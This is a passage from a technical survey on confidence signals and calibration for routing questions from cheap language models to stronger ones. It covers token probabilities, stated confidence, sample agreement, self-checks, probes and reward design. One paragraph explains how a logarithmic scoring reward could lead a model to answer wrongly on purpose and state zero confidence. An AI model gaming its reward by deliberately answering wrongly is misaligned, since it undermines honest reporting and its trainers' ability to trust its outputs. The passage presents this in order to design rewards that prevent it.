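| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The cheap models matter most for consultation, and they differ greatly. GPT-5 Nano came fairly close to the best models, although it gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than guessing at random and stating 25% confidence would have done, and worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its stated confidences were either around 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to its accuracy. A developer therefore has to test the particular model, since a newer one may be worse.

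*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models, including GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached. This varied the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables provide the true probabilities for comparison. For the one-year margin, the average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. Over all margins, the average calibration error was 0.037 for the five reasoning models and 0.150 for the six chat models. Claude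 Haiku 3, a small chat model, gave an average probability of 79.8% when the true figure was 53.0%.

In models from the second half of 2026, stated confidence is still an unreliable sign of whether an answer is right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right on 97.1% of the items. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but was right on only 84.3%, while Claude Fable 5 stated 89.3% and was right on 97.1%. Sánchez reports that on a harder task, searching financial documents for linked facts, the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

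Other recent evidence is mixed. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared models that judge whether a text is faithful to its source, and found that the stated confidence of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fit their judgments better than their predecessors' did. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which the stated confidence of all seven frontier models tested failed a validity check.

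A model can also forecast its success before it starts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which is useful but far from perfect. The study left out conjectures with forecasts below 50%, which probably made the ranking harder.

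### Agreement among repeated samples

Instead of asking for a confidence, a developer can run the same question several times and count how often the answers match. If $\tilde y$ is the answer under test and $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_M$ are the samples, the signal is

$$c=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i=\tilde y].$$

If four of five samples agree with the answer, its confidence is 0.8. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the answers have to be comparable, so with free text the developer must first group those that mean the same thing.

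Xiong and colleagues found that measuring agreement among five sampled answers, rather than asking GPT-3.5 to state its confidence, raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93 on school mathematics. The gain was smaller on professional law, from 0.52 to 0.66, and on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, from 0.60 to 0.61. This is probably because calculation errors tend to produce different wrong numbers, whereas a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong samples agree with one another. A model that has learned a false fact will also repeat it across samples. Paraphrasing the question for each sample, or adding a misleading hint to see whether the model changed its answer, worked slightly worse on average than repeating the same prompt.

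Xiong and colleagues also weighted each sample by its stated confidence. With GPT-4, this raised the AUROC on business ethics from 0.56 to 0.84 but lowered it on school mathematics from 0.84 to 0.41. The average over six tasks didn't change.

The main drawback of repeated sampling is its cost, which grows in proportion to the number of samples, while each further sample helps less. If one attempt costs a tenth as much as an oracle answer, five attempts cost half as much as an oracle answer before the policy has decided whether to consult the oracle. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, consider repeated sampling poorly suited to saving money for this reason. It makes more sense when an oracle answer costs a hundred times as much as one attempt.

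### Checking its own answer

The weaker model can also check its own answer. In *AutoMix* (2023), Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues give the model the source passage, the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is correct according to the passage. The prompt includes four worked examples. The model repeats this check eight times with some randomness, and the share of "correct" verdicts is the signal.

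In one case, a passage said that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong first drank tea in about 2737 BC, but Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters answered that he "took it in 1990". When it checked its own answer, the model rejected it because the passage never mentioned 1990. The self-check did worse on a news story about a badly burned boy. Asked how long his recovery would take, the model answered that he would never recover, which was close to the reference answer of a "lifelong recovery". It then rejected this answer because the article said he was recovering.

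Aggarwal and colleagues count the eight checks as a single extra call to the weaker model, because reading the long passage accounts for most of the cost and the verdicts are short. Each question then costs 2 units instead of 1 before any hand-over. GPT-4 cost 60 to 200 units in their experiments, so the extra unit hardly mattered. If the oracle cost 10 units, the system would stop being cheaper than the oracle alone once it handed over 80% of questions, rather than 90%.

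AutoMix also has a version that accounts for questions that neither model can answer well. It treats the score as noisy evidence about how well each model would do. From as few as 50 questions answered by both models, it estimates how often each score occurs with each combination of the two models' results. It then chooses the action with the highest expected performance minus cost. Only nine scores are possible, from 0 to 8 "correct" verdicts, so the finished policy is a lookup table. On questions about research papers, with Mistral 7B as the weaker model, the policy kept some answers with very low scores because GPT-4 was unlikely to do better.

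Aggarwal and colleagues measured the accuracy each method gained per unit of extra spending and compared it with the gain from using GPT-4 for everything. Across five data sets and three weaker models, the lookup version gained between 8.5% and 157% more per unit than that baseline. A plain threshold on the score did almost as well in most cases, but once did slightly worse than the baseline. FrugalGPT's trained scorer ranged from 17% worse to 87% better.

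All five data sets provide a passage or dialogue that the model can check its answer against. Aggarwal and colleagues exclude factual recall and common-sense questions, where the model would have to check its answer against the same knowledge that produced it. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, a higher score didn't reliably mean a better answer even with a passage to check.

A check that needs less compute is to ask the model once whether the answer is true and use the probability of the token "true" as its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models asked this way are biased towards their own answers. They showed six models the same answer either as part of the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Confidence measured by the "true" token was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference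 was 18 points when models stated a percentage and 27 when they used a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high".

The remedy is to paste the answer into the user's message before asking about it, which lowered the calibration error by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. These improvements may be smaller in practice, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options of each question. Three-quarters of the answers were therefore wrong, which created more opportunities for overconfidence.

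### A token trained to express confidence

A developer who can change the weaker model's weights can train it to signal how reliable its answer is. *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Self-REF, in which the model ends its answer with one of two new tokens that mean "confident" or "unsure".

To make the training data, the untrained model answers a set of questions with known solutions. A program adds the "confident" token to each right answer and the "unsure" token to each wrong one, then drops some of the wrong answers to balance the two groups. Training on these examples minimises

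$$-\sum_{\text{right}}\bigl[\log P(\hat y\mid x)+\log P(\text{confident}\mid x,\hat y)\bigr]-\sum_{\text{wrong}}\log P(\text{unsure}\mid x,\hat y).$$

The second sum leaves out $\log P(\hat y\mid x)$ because including it would teach the model to repeat its wrong answers. When Chuang and colleagues added that term, the system became less accurate.

After training, the policy doesn't have to accept the token as a plain yes or no. It reads the probabilities of both tokens and computes

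$$c=\frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident})+P(\text{unsure})}.$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a confidence of 0.75, and the policy sends the question to the stronger model if this confidence is below the threshold. This adds only one token per question.

Chuang and colleagues measured how many questions Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had to hand over to the 70-billion version for the pair to match the larger model's accuracy:

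| Signal | MMLU | OpenbookQA (science) | GSM8K (mathematics) | MedQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 100% | 75% | 92% | 100% |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it is confident | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Token probability, untrained model | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Token probability, trained model | 90% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Confidence token | 39% | 49% | 65% | 40% |

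The training also taught the smaller model about the subject, but the larger model had no such training. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last two rows, which both use a trained model. The confidence token still has a large advantage on MMLU and MedQA, but a small one in mathematics.

The smaller model's confidence labels were wrong in both directions. It gave a wrong answer to a question about the number of clock cycles a processor needs and marked it "confident". It answered a question about Henry VIII and the Church of England correctly but marked the answer "unsure", so the policy handed the question to the stronger model unnecessarily.

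The signal also weakened on unfamiliar material. After training on OpenbookQA only, the Llama model had to pass 70% of MMLU questions to the stronger model instead of 39%. Chuang and colleagues call this loss slight, which is true of their other model, Mistral 7B (75% instead of 70%), but not of Llama.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers passed between its layers, to predict whether the model's answer is right. It requires open weights and a set of answers already marked right or wrong, but adds little computation per question.

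Some evidence suggests that a model's activations contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites work by Miao and Ungar, who found that simple linear probes can read from the activations both how likely an answer is to be right and what confidence the model will state. The two lie in unrelated directions, so a model can state high confidence while its activations indicate a probable mistake.

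Warren and Dras read the intermediate layers of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. A model normally converts only its last layer's output into token probabilities. They applied the same conversion $\phi$ to the output $h^{(j)}$ of earlier layers:

$$q_j(y\mid x)=\text{softmax}\bigl(\phi(h^{(j)})\bigr)_y.$$

The intermediate layers show how early each option became likely and whether the preferred option kept changing from layer to layer. A classifier used these values to predict when the 13-billion-parameter model was wrong and the 70-billion-parameter model was right. The intermediate layers alone were a better signal than the final probability. Warren and Dras also added a small model that estimates the larger model's accuracy from the question text, which supplies part of the missing $q$ in the gain rule. The improvements reduced hand-overs by up to 42.5%.

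Gupta and colleagues tried something similar with FLAN-T5. Adding the smaller model's last-layer activations to their trained network helped slightly. Adding the larger model's first-layer activations helped more, especially in classification, but a policy can use those only if it can run part of the larger model.

A trained predictor isn't always worth the effort, since plain token probabilities beat the one that Bouchard trained to predict correctness.

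### Choosing a signal

None of these experiments tested all six signals on the same model, so there is no overall ranking. In practice, the developer's access to the model limits the choice. If the weaker model runs behind a service that returns only text, the developer can use stated confidence, agreement or self-checking, and agreement has the best evidence where answers are short and errors vary. If token probabilities are available, they are a sensible starting point because the model already computes them. Training a token or a probe is worth considering when the developer has the weights and many marked answers from the same kind of task.

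| Signal | Extra cost per question | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | Length bias, distortion from chat training |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only | Overconfidence on hard questions, very uneven among cheap models |
| Agreement among samples | One attempt per sample | Text only, comparable answers | Repeated mistakes look like certainty |
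| Self-checking | About one more call | Text only, ideally a source passage | Bias towards the model's own answers |
| Trained token | One token | Weights and marked answers | Can weaken on unfamiliar tasks |
| Probe | Very little | Activations and marked answers | Evidence mostly from older models and multiple-choice questions |

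## How calibration decides whether asking helps

A consultation policy can use a confidence signal in two ways. It can send the questions with the lowest confidence to the stronger model until the budget runs out, or it can consult whenever confidence falls below a threshold calculated from the price. The first method uses only the order of the confidence values, so how well they rank right answers above wrong ones limits how good the cost-accuracy curve can be. The threshold method also needs the values themselves to be accurate, so calibration determines whether the policy chooses the right point on that curve.

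### Perfect calibration without ranking power

A weaker model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. The same is true of any model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

That single 60% figure is still enough to choose between always asking and never asking. If the oracle is right 90% of the time and each request carries a penalty of 0.10, always asking has a net value of $0.90-0.10=0.80$ per question and never asking has a net value of 0.60, so always asking is better. But the figure can't show which questions to send. Suppose the weaker model is actually right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half. Sending only the hard half would give a success rate of 0.90 with an average penalty of 0.05 per question, for a net value of 0.85. If a policy that assigns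 60% to every question sends half of them, it has to choose them at random. Its success rate is then 0.75 and its net value 0.70, which is worse than sending them all.

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* works out what this means for a quality target. If the cheap model is right 90% of the time, the expensive one 99%, and the developer wants 98%, then without any ranking power the share $\varphi$ sent to the expensive model has to satisfy

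$$(1-\varphi)\,0.90+\varphi\,0.99=0.98,$$

which gives 88.9%. Better calibration wouldn't reduce this share at all.

The largest test of how ranking power affects hand-overs is *Confident or Seek Stronger* (Chuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It covered more than 1,500 settings, combining eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters), two larger ones (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o mini), 14 data sets and eight confidence signals. For each signal, the researchers measured how well it separated the small model's right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC), then plotted accuracy against the share of questions handed over. The signals with the highest AUROC also gave the best accuracy curves. Probes on the small model's activations and a score based on average token probability did best. Stated confidence did badly, whether the model gave it along with the answer or in a second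 round.

No confidence signal worked well in every case. The probability that Phi-3.5-mini assigned to "true" when checking its own answer worked well on a set of arithmetic problems but failed on common-sense questions. With a good signal, the small models could be very reliable on some questions. A model with 4 billion parameters was nearly as accurate as GPT-4o mini on the fifth of physical common-sense questions where the small model was most confident.

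*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* measured how well low confidence identifies questions that the small model gets wrong and the large one gets right, which is closer to measuring the gain from asking. The average AUROC was 0.705 on topic classification, 0.612 on reading comprehension and 0.510 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of knowledge and reasoning questions. When half the questions went to the large model, choosing them by confidence beat random choice by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points on topic classification and by 1.4 to 4.7 on reading comprehension. It had no consistent advantage on MMLU-ProX-Lite, because the small models were often highly confident when wrong.

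Rescaling confidence scores without changing their order can't repair a signal that ranks the models badly. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) studies a system in which several language models discuss a problem and a router uses their confidence to decide which one speaks. In the main mathematics setting, a correction cut the calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008. In two settings with Gemma models, however, picking the most confident speaker did 5.6 and 11.2 points worse than picking one at random, and a correction that keeps the order would have picked the same speakers.

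### A good ranking on the wrong scale

Suppose a weaker model ranks its answers usefully but is overconfident. It states confidences of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 equally often, and its true accuracy is always 0.20 lower. The oracle is right 90% of the time on every question and asking it carries a penalty of 0.10, so asking improves the expected score when the weaker model's true accuracy is below 0.80.

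| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Gain minus price | Trusting the stated figure | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.05 | Keep | Ask |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | +0.15 | Keep | Ask |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | +0.25 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | +0.35 | Ask | Ask |

A policy that takes the stated figures at face value asks about half the questions. Its success rate is $(0.75+0.65+0.90+0.90)/4=0.80$ and it spends 0.05, so its net value is 0.75. Subtracting 0.20 from each figure shows that every question is worth asking about. Asking about all of them raises the success rate to 0.90, the spending to 0.10, and the net value to 0.80.

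The AUROC is 0.63 in both cases. If the company limits consultation to half the questions instead of setting a price, both versions send the questions with stated confidences of 0.75 and 0.65, and both succeed 80% of the time, so the correction makes no difference.

A developer could also leave the confidences alone and move the threshold. Asking whenever the stated confidence is below 1.00 gives the same decisions as correcting the confidences and asking below 0.80. Finding either the new threshold or the correction takes marked answers, so neither method saves data. But the developer can reuse corrected confidences when the price or the oracle changes, whereas a threshold found by trial is right for only one price and one oracle.

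### What a wrong decision costs

Each wrong decision loses the distance between the true gain and the price. Let $g(x)$ be the true gain from asking about question $x$, and $c$ the price. Averaged over all questions, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,|g(x)-c|\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{the policy decides wrongly on }x]\,\Bigr].$$

In the example, trusting the stated figures leads to wrong decisions on two groups, each containing a quarter of the questions. Their distances are 0.05 and 0.15, so the loss is $0.25\times0.05+0.25\times0.15=0.05$, which is the difference between 0.80 and 0.75.

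How much a model loses from a given error in confidence therefore depends on the price of asking. With the same overconfidence, the model loses 0.05 at prices of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. It loses nothing at 0.50, because no group is worth asking about at that price and the model doesn't ask.

When the oracle is equally good on every question, calibration error limits this loss. Suppose the model states a confidence $s$ for a group of answers whose true accuracy is $a$. The policy decides wrongly only if the threshold lies between $s$ and $a$. The group's loss per question is then the distance from $a$ to the threshold, which is at most the distance from $a$ to $s$. Averaged over groups, the loss compared with the best use of the same signal is therefore at most the calibration error. Here the loss is 0.05 and the limit is 0.20. Based on the calibration errors on ConfidenceBench, the loss per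 question could be as high as roughly 0.08 with GPT-5 Nano and 0.34 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

The limit covers only the loss from a poorly scaled confidence score. It is zero for a model that reports 60% confidence on every question, even though a signal that identified the hard half of those questions would add 0.05.

### When a correction changes which questions go to the oracle

Suppose a correction $h$ preserves the order of the confidences, so that $h(s_i)<h(s_j)$ whenever $s_i<s_j$. The half of the questions with the lowest confidence is then the same before and after the correction. Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves order in this way. Some other corrections give several different confidences the same new value, but the policy can break these ties with the original confidences and still send the same questions.

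Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two answer options. This correction divides the model's raw scores by a number $T$ before the softmax, and a $T$ above 1 lowers the highest probability. With $T=2$, the result is the same as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Take two invented questions with four options each:

| Question | Probabilities before | Top probability before | Top probability after, $T=2$ |
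|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

Before the correction, a policy that can send only one question sends A. Afterwards it sends B, because the three small probabilities in B grow more than the probability of the single rival answer in A. Hao and colleagues write that their corrections leave the ranking of answers unchanged. This is true of Platt scaling, but temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only when there are two options.

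Correcting confidences also matters when a policy compares those of two models, since one model may be more overconfident than the other. In an invented example, the small model is right on 50% of one group of questions and 80% of a second, while the large model is right on 80% and 90%. The first group should go to the large model, because the gain there is 30 points instead of 10. But if the small model states confidences of 80% and 85%, and the large model 85% and 97%, the apparent gains are 5 and 12 points, and the policy sends the second group instead.

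Hao and colleagues' cascade depends on such a comparison. They calibrate both models' confidences on questions with known answers, then sort those questions into 15 equal groups by the small model's confidence. In each group, they subtract the small model's average confidence from the large model's. When a new question arrives, the small model answers it and its confidence determines the group, so the system can decide whether to use the large model without running it first. It keeps the small model's answer if the difference in that group is among the smallest, and otherwise runs the large model.

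They tested this with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on two sets of programming problems, school mathematics, science questions and MMLU. On all five, the corrected version was more accurate than the uncorrected one at every share of questions kept by the small model. They show this difference only as curves. For the corrected version they also give the average share of the performance gap recovered over all budgets, where random choice scores 0.5:

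| Method | MMLU | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected confidences, Platt scaling | 0.701 | 0.750 | 0.690 |
| Corrected confidences, temperature scaling | 0.701 | 0.759 | 0.677 |
| Best router from the RouteLLM project | 0.550 | 0.623 | 0.591 |

Neither the choice of correction nor the number of groups, between 5 and 100, made much difference. In an image-recognition test where the small model was already well calibrated, correction barely changed performance.

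This is the most direct evidence that calibration improves a cascade, but it comes from a system that compares two models' confidences. A cascade that used only the small model's confidence would get no such benefit from Platt scaling at a fixed budget. Hao and colleagues also don't include a simpler rule among their baselines. The marked questions used for the correction already show how often each model is right in each group, so a developer could compare those accuracies directly, without using the large model's confidence.

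Warren and Dras used a trained classifier to compare the two models, because they didn't expect their estimate for the larger model to be on the same scale as the smaller model's confidence. The classifier learns how to weigh the two numbers against each other, so neither has to be calibrated beforehand.

Confidence scores also need a common scale when one model works on several kinds of question. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, the policy ranked English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu questions together by confidence and sent the lowest-ranked ones to the large model. The share sent differed by up to 30 percentage points between languages. Sending the same share from each language removed the difference with little loss of overall accuracy. If a model's confidence is 20 points too high in one language and accurate in another, correcting each language separately changes which questions come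 first in the common list, even though the order within each language stays the same.

Suppose estimates of the gain from asking are calibrated, so that questions with an estimated gain of 0.30 have an average gain of 0.30, and likewise for every other estimate. Then the best way to use them is to ask whenever the estimated gain exceeds the price of asking.

### Retraining the weaker model to separate right from wrong

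Since rescaling alone rarely improves the order, a developer who can change the weaker model's weights may want to retrain it so that right and wrong answers get different confidences. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, propose a training loss for this called Gatekeeper. Training starts from a model that already knows the task and treats its right and wrong predictions differently:

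$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{right}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

For a right prediction, the first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(y)$, which pushes the probability of the right answer $y$ higher. For a wrong prediction, the second part measures how far the model's probabilities $p_k$ are from an even spread over the $K$ options:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\log\frac{p_k}{1/K}.$$

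If the model assigns 70% probability to a wrong option out of four, training pushes all four probabilities towards 25%. The model learns to be unsure about that question but doesn't learn the right answer. With language models, the loss applies to each token separately.

Raising the setting $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, shifts training from mostly making the model unsure when it is wrong to mostly strengthening what it already gets right.

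Rabanser and colleagues score the result by comparing its cost-accuracy curve with an ideal one that sends exactly the small model's mistakes to the large model. Suppose the small model is right 75% of the time and the large one 94%. The ideal curve reaches 94% after sending a quarter of the questions, while sending a random quarter reaches only about 80%. The score is the share of the area between the random and ideal curves that the real policy covers, so random choice scores 0 and the ideal scores 1. A perfect router would do better than this ideal curve because it would first send the mistakes that the large model can fix.

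The Gatekeeper paper tests its method on image classifiers, on Gemma language models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and on models that describe images. Low values of $\alpha$ improved the score most. On two sets of school science questions, the score rose to about 7 times that of the untuned small model (ARC-Easy) and about 10 times (ARC-Challenge). The untuned model must have been close to random choice for the factors to be this large. Simply telling the small model to answer with low confidence when unsure, or to reply "N", didn't reliably help.

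However, low values of $\alpha$ also made the small model less accurate, because it gave up on harder questions. High values maintained or sometimes slightly raised its accuracy, but improved the choice of questions less.

Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, repeated the image experiments and show how much this matters in use. They kept the threshold at 0.7 for every version, so the small image classifier passed on any picture for which its highest probability was below 0.7. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes:

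| $\alpha$ | CIFAR-10, score | CIFAR-10, accuracy of the pair | CIFAR-100, score | CIFAR-100, accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.861 | 58.4% | 0.986 | 68.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.743 | 90.0% | 0.748 | 72.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.686 | 92.2% | 0.667 | 74.4% |
| Large model alone | – | 94.1% | – | 77.1% |

The version with the best score produced the least accurate pair on both sets. On CIFAR-10, that pair did worse than the untuned small model alone, which was right on 75.2% of the pictures. This was partly because the small model itself had become less accurate. The fixed threshold may also have suited some versions better than others, and Mitra and colleagues don't separate the two effects. A developer using Gatekeeper should therefore choose $\alpha$ and the threshold together, based on the accuracy and cost of the whole system.

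### Rewarding honest confidence

In ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution, and stating 100% confidence in a wrong answer costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $s$ after its answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

$$R=r-(s-r)^2,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

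$$p-\bigl[p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2\bigr]=p^2-(s-p)^2.$$

The second term is zero only when $s=p$, so for any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the answer's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. For a worse answer with a 40% chance, the expected reward is only 0.16 when the model states 40%.

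Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, the model could get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but even when it is added to the reward for a right answer, the model can still gain by answering wrongly on purpose. A model that honestly states 50% would get $0.5+\ln 0.5=-0.19$ on average, while one that gives a deliberately wrong answer and states 0% would get 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their result holds for scoring rules with bounded penalties, such as the Brier score, provided the correctness reward has enough weight.

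They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To make some questions uncertain, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them. The model trained with the new reward was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training. The table compares its stated confidence with three signals taken from the ordinarily trained model, on HotpotQA and on six other data sets:

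| Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate model trained to predict correctness | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, trained with the Brier score | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

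On HotpotQA, the average token probability has the best ranking power and almost the worst calibration. A policy with a fixed budget might well use it, since it requires no extra computation. A policy that calculates its threshold from a price would do better with the confidence trained on the Brier score, or would first need to correct the token probabilities. Damani and colleagues didn't test any of the signals in a cascade, so how much each would save remains to be measured.

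The new reward also improved ranking power from 0.50 to 0.69, which rescaling the confidences couldn't have done. In training, the model learned to write a short analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence, which raised the average reply from 92 tokens to 249. Leaving the analysis out reduced the average to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09, still far lower than after ordinary training. A consultation policy that uses the analysis has to generate the extra tokens for every question, including those that never reach the oracle.

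The gains were smaller after training on mathematics problems. Calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate model matched this and ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. More recent work starts from the same reward, including *RL-ARC* (2026), which also trains reasoning models to state their confidence.

### When the questions change

Every correction and every threshold is based on past questions. In the Brier-score experiment, the calibration error was 0.03 on questions like those used in training and 0.21 on other data sets, so a threshold that was nearly right for questions like the training ones could be far off for the others.

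An outdated correction can do as much harm as no correction. Suppose the overconfident model from the earlier example moves to easier questions, on which its stated confidence levels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 are accurate. The old correction still subtracts 0.20, so the policy asks about every question and has a net value of 0.80. If it asked only about the two lower groups, its success rate would be 0.90, and subtracting 0.05 for asking would leave a net value of 0.85. The loss is again 0.05, this time because the model asks too often.

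The comparison of eight signals by Chuang and colleagues seems at first to show that thresholds transfer well. They held out one data set at a time and used combined samples from the other 13 to set thresholds for sending various shares of questions to the large model. On the held-out data set, the resulting curves closely matched those from thresholds set on that data set itself. They attribute this to the spread of confidences, which depended mainly on the small model and the signal, and hardly at all on the questions.

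This helps a policy with a fixed budget, because the threshold will send about the expected share of questions. But it can be a problem for a policy based on a price. If a model's confidences have the same spread on questions it gets right 80% of the time as on questions it gets right 50% of the time, its average confidence is the same on both, so it can't be calibrated on both. The threshold would send the same share of each, when it should send more of the harder questions.

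In *C³*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how well thresholds transfer from one language to another. They trained a cascade of four older language models on English sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other, then used it in 14 more languages. In Thai, the smallest model had a calibration error of about 0.40. It was more than 80% confident on around half the pairs but right on only about 40% of these, so the cascade accepted many wrong answers.

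One remedy for poor calibration is to keep the size of the raw scores constant during training, which discourages extreme confidence, and then apply temperature scaling. In Thai, this cut the smallest model's calibration error to 0.09 and raised the cascade's accuracy from 70.7% to 74.1% when the cascade was limited to half the largest model's computation. In Spanish, where the original calibration error was only 0.13, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.1% to 81.8%. The average over all 15 languages rose from 76.2% to 77.3%. The change in training may also have improved the models in other ways, so better calibration may not account for all of the gain.

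Overconfidence can also make it impossible to set a threshold that sends enough questions to a stronger model. When Lu and colleagues tried an ordinary cascade of Llama 2 models on a paraphrase task, the confidences were so close to 1 that even the highest usable threshold sent few questions to the larger models. The cascade ran at least 4.89 times as fast as the largest model, and they could not give up some of that speed for more accuracy by changing the threshold.

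A fixed threshold is especially risky if a model becomes more confident as its input gets worse. Mitra and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested their image cascade on sequences of pictures with gradually increasing blur, snow, fog or noise. On CIFAR-10, the cascade's accuracy fell from 92.2% to between 80% and 85%. The smaller model should have passed more pictures to the larger one, but the share it passed fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%. Predictions also changed less from one picture to the next, so someone watching only for erratic output might have thought the system was working better.

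Adding noise to individual pictures disrupted the ranking of the smaller model's confidence scores as well as their scale. The score for choosing which CIFAR-10 pictures to pass on fell from 0.686 to about 0.35, even though with mild noise the larger model was still right on 84% of the pictures and the smaller one on 67%. On CIFAR-100 with severe noise, both models were right less than 10% of the time, so passing pictures on was useless however well the smaller model chose them.

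Ranking usually weakens gradually, though. Hao and colleagues tested their corrected image cascade on pictures with three levels of damage. On average, it recovered 0.80 of the gap on clean pictures, 0.64 with the worst noise, 0.60 with the worst blur and 0.54 with the worst fog. Even in the worst fog, it did slightly better than random choice.

The policy itself can also change the questions. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) tests a system that generates several candidate answers and uses confidence to select one. Among single answers with a stated confidence of 80 to 90%, 92% were right. After selection, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. This is expected when choosing the highest of several noisy estimates, because the highest is often too high by chance. A developer who samples five answers and keeps the most confident one should therefore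 fit the correction to answers selected in the same way.

Two precautions follow from these results. First, a policy can calculate its threshold from recent traffic, for example by asking about any question whose confidence is in the lowest 20% of the last thousand. This keeps spending steady when the confidence scale shifts, and it needs no marked answers. Second, to check whether 20% is still the right share, the developer has to mark some recent answers, including ones the weaker model gave without asking. With 100 marked answers from a group whose true accuracy is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4 percentage points. That is often precise enough, because a wrong decision about whether to ask does little harm when the group's accuracy is close to the threshold.

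## Training a model when to ask

In the policies described so far, a rule outside the weaker model compares a confidence signal with a threshold. A developer can instead make asking for help one of the model's own actions and train the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model then needs no explicit estimate of $p$ or $q$. It attempts problems both with and without help, and training favours the attempts that receive more reward, so the reward determines what the model learns about asking.

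### What different rewards teach

Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for asking. If the model's average reward is $p$ when it doesn't ask and $q$ when it does, training makes it ask more often whenever $q$ is even slightly above $p$. In the invented workload with three kinds of question, asking raises accuracy by 2 percentage points on easy questions, 55 on hard ones and 5 on those beyond both models, so a model trained this way would end up asking about all of them.

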